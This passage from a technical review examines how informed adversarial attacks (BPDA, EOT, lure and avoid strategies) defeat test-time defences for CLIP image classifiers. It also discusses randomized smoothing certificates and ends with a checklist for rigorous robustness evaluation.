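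*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) set the standard for attacking defences that include a non-differentiable step, such as rounding. The attacker runs the step as normal but computes the gradient as if the step had returned its input unchanged. This method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works best when the step's output stays close to its input.

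Randomness needs a different remedy. If the defence crops or rotates the picture at random, a gradient computed for one crop may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore averages over k random draws:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(F_j(x+\delta),y\big)$$

Expectation over transformation (EOT), from another 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues, averages gradients over independent random draws. If the random part of a single gradient is three times as large as the useful part, averaging 36 draws shrinks it to half the useful part. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) added in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the attack has to fit the particular defence, including every step that blocks gradients.

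*DRIFT*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers (not the robot study of the same name), reports that accuracy on four ordinary classifiers fell close to zero with either JPEG compression or a defence built on random transformations, under 40-step attacks at 4/255 that took the defence into account. CLIPure's withdrawn scores were a case of gradient masking on CLIP itself, and its diffusion version also failed when an attack approximated the gradients.

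### What informed attacks did

| Defence | Test | Attack on plain CLIP | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Six datasets, 4/255, 10 steps | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| ATAC | Six datasets, 4/255, 10 steps | 79.7% | 7.7% |
| MAC | Ten datasets, 4/255, 100 steps | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| Backdoor as Probe | ImageNet | 39.6% | 27.2% |

**TTC.** Xing and colleagues wrote out an informed attack on their own defence but published no results for it. TTC's counterattack is itself a search by gradient steps, so they replace it with a single step that the attacker can differentiate:

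$$x\;\to\;x+\delta_0+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\,\|\phi(x+\delta_0)-\phi(x)\|$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the random starting noise and $\eta$ is the step size. The attacker then looks for a picture that CLIP still gets wrong after this step.

*ATAC* tested two strategies against TTC, each with ten attack steps. The "lure" strategy lets the counterattack run and searches for an image that is misclassified afterwards. The "avoid" strategy makes the image pass TTC's stability test as an ordinary image, so the counterattack never starts. TTC's accuracy fell to 1.1% under "lure" and 2.4% under "avoid".

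**ATAC**, the same paper's own defence, compares a picture's embedding with the embeddings of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences all point in the same direction, it treats the picture as attacked and shifts the embedding along that direction.

In its standard results over 13 datasets, ATAC classified 80.9% of attacked pictures correctly but only 60.2% of unaltered ones. True robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unaltered pictures, because the attacker is always allowed to leave a picture unchanged. The attack clearly missed many perturbations that work.

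*ATAC*'s explanation is that ordinary PGD pushes the embedding straight away from the right class, so a defence that finds the direction of the push can reverse it. *ATAC* tested this by raising the attack budget to 127.5/255, and accuracy on six datasets rose from 81.4% to 88.7%. At that budget an attacker could turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier could then do better than chance.

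Attacks that reveal less to the defence lowered accuracy much further, even though they weren't adapted to it. Accuracy was 54.1% when PGD stopped at the first misclassification, 37.5% when it attacked the embedding without using labels, and 35.4% when it targeted a chosen wrong class.

The informed attacks then reduced ATAC's accuracy to 7.7% with the lure strategy and 24.6% with the avoid strategy. These averages, like those in the table, are calculated from the results for each dataset and differ from the paper's printed averages by up to 3 points. The percentages are all multiples of 1/240, so the test probably used about 240 pictures per dataset.

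On the same six datasets, the PMG-AFT encoder, which Xing and colleagues had fine-tuned on attacked images, kept 7.6% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. ATAC's large lead over adversarial fine-tuning therefore disappears once the attacker knows about ATAC. ATAC is still more accurate on unaltered images, at 57% against PMG-AFT's 34%. But ten steps is a short attack, and a longer one might lower ATAC's 7.7% further.

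*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* introduces **MAC**, which runs a counterattack on two views of the picture and combines the results. Its developers tested it with an informed attack that runs the whole defence at each of 100 steps but computes the gradient as if the defence did nothing. Accuracy fell from 45.2% to 17.5%.

A better attack would probably lower this further. MAC's counterattack can move every pixel value by up to 8/255, so treating it as doing nothing is crude. The defence also depends heavily on randomness. Without the small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, its accuracy under the ordinary attack was only 6.0%. Averaging over many random draws is designed to overcome that kind of protection, but each attack step averages over only two views.

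The same study also ran its attack on other defences. R-TPT, the prompt-tuning method, scored 36.2%, compared with 37.5% under ordinary PGD. This is not evidence that R-TPT resists informed attackers, because the attack was designed for MAC. An attack on R-TPT itself would have to run the prompt tuning and the weighting of views inside every step, and average over many sets of random views.

*Backdoor as Probe* describes a defence that edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked pictures produce a strong internal signal. The defence then corrects the flagged pictures with three gradient steps. An informed attack lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 12 points, the smallest loss in the table. But the attack's objective includes only the classifier and the detector, not the correction, so the 27.2% accuracy under this attack is probably too high.

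Jiang and colleagues, who proposed DOC, acknowledge that specially designed attacks can defeat test-time defences, and they call diverse counterattacks essential to resisting adaptive attacks. But neither their paper nor its supplement includes an attack that takes DOC into account. An attacker could probably start from the attack on TTC and average over the randomness that DOC adds.

### What if the attacker can't know?

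Some researchers object that it is too strict to assume the attacker knows the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) argues that a realistic attacker can download CLIP but cannot know what a company does to images before classifying them, so it computes all its attacks on plain CLIP. Malik and colleagues make the same assumption for vision-language models and call it a black-box setting, even though the attacker has the model's weights and gradients.

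Some attackers have no particular defence in mind, such as someone who posts altered pictures online to mislead any system that uses CLIP. For these attackers, the right measure is accuracy under attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. TTC or MAC would do some good here, even if a determined attacker could get past them.

Keeping the defence secret gives less protection than this suggests, because an attacker can guess its general type. Using only plain CLIP, the DI²-FGSM attack randomly resizes the picture while computing the perturbation, which makes the perturbation less sensitive to small geometric changes. In the MAC study's tests at 4/255, DI²-FGSM lowered MAC's accuracy from 45.2% to 21.3%, nearly as far as the informed attack did, and R-TPT's from 37.5% to 20.8%.

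The most effective uninformed attack also depends on the defence. In the same study, TTC kept 42.3% against the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 6.8% against 100 steps of PGD. TTC seems to undo a perturbation more easily when it only just changes the answer. ATAC, by contrast, did worse when PGD stopped at the first mistake.

More attack steps may also reduce a defence's accuracy. On nine of the datasets that both studies used, mostly ones with closely related classes, TTC's accuracy averaged 16.7% under ten-step PGD in Xing and colleagues' tests, but 6.8% under 100 steps in the MAC study. Some of that gap may come from TTC's settings, since its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures in the MAC study looks closer to that of the two-step version than the five-step one. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) also reports that existing test-time defences degrade sharply as attacks get stronger.

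Computing time is not much of an obstacle for an informed attacker either. *ATAC* presents the longer time needed to attack its defence as an advantage over TTC, but an informed attack takes only about 0.65 seconds per image, compared with about 0.15 for TTC.

### Ten tries at a random defence

An attacker can also just try again. Suppose a random defence classifies an altered picture correctly with probability 0.6 on each independent try. The chance that it gets all ten tries right is

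$$0.6^{10}\approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%. Anyone who can submit the same picture ten times, and needs only one mistake, will almost certainly succeed without knowing anything about the defence.

A robust accuracy of 60% doesn't show whether an attacker can beat a defence by repeating the attack. If the defence classifies the same 60% of pictures correctly every time, repetition changes nothing. But if it has a 60% chance of classifying any picture correctly on each try, it will classify hardly any of them correctly ten times in a row. An experimenter has to run the defence several times on each picture to tell which is the case.

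The defender can also use repetition, by classifying the picture many times and returning the majority answer. If each run is right with probability 0.6, the majority of 101 runs is right about 98% of the time. This takes 101 times the computation, and an informed attacker can still look for a perturbation that pushes each run's probability of being right below one half.

### What a guarantee would add

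A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the model's prediction for a particular image. The proof holds whatever the attacker knows, so certificates give a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy, whereas attacks can give only an upper bound.

Randomized smoothing gets such a proof from a majority vote. The system adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the noise's standard deviation and p the probability, above one half, that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the answer can't change for any perturbation shorter than

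$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p = 0.98, the radius R is about 0.51. The system can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee carries a small, known chance of error.

The radius is a Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so small changes to many values can exceed it. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture by 1/255 gives a length of about 1.52. A radius of 0.51 therefore covers changing every value by at most about 0.34/255, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. Covering a change of 1/255 to every value with σ = 0.5, a standard deviation of about 128 grey levels, would require about 99.9% of the noisy copies to agree.

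*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) applied smoothing directly to CLIP, which raised average accuracy under attack from 4.0% to 24.7% at a budget of 0.5, but the smoothed CLIP was still vulnerable at 1.0. These results come from specific attacks, so they don't guarantee accuracy against others. The paper's own method uses a text-to-image diffusion model to improve on plain smoothing. Its certified accuracy, which is guaranteed against any attack within the budget, was higher than the other methods' accuracy under attack on every dataset and at both budgets. If the budgets are Euclidean lengths, as is usual for smoothing, even a guarantee at 1.0 doesn't cover every attack that changes pixel values by up to 1/255.

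Unlike ordinary classifiers, CLIP also lets users write new class descriptions at any time. Each new set makes a new classifier that needs its own certificate, which has to be computed from many noisy copies of each image. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) avoids much of this work by treating the new classifier as a slightly altered version of one already certified.

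### What a convincing test needs

For a defence without a certificate, the evidence has to come from attacks that make a serious effort to defeat it. The failures above suggest these requirements:

1. Attack the complete system, with the detector, the correction and any voting inside every attack step. Report the result beside the one for plain CLIP.
2. Check for gradient masking. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, and should be no better than guessing at 127.5/255. If an attack without gradients, such as Square Attack, does more damage than one with gradients, the gradients are probably at fault.
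3. Increase the number of attack steps and random draws until accuracy stops falling, and publish both numbers.
4. Use several objectives, including a chosen wrong class, the embedding alone, and both luring and avoiding the defence. Count a picture as robust only if every attack on it fails.
5. Run a random defence repeatedly on each altered picture, and report how many pictures survive every try.
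6. Report accuracy on the same pictures without an attack. If the attacked pictures score higher, the attack is too weak.
7. Release the code so that people who didn't build the defence can try to break it.
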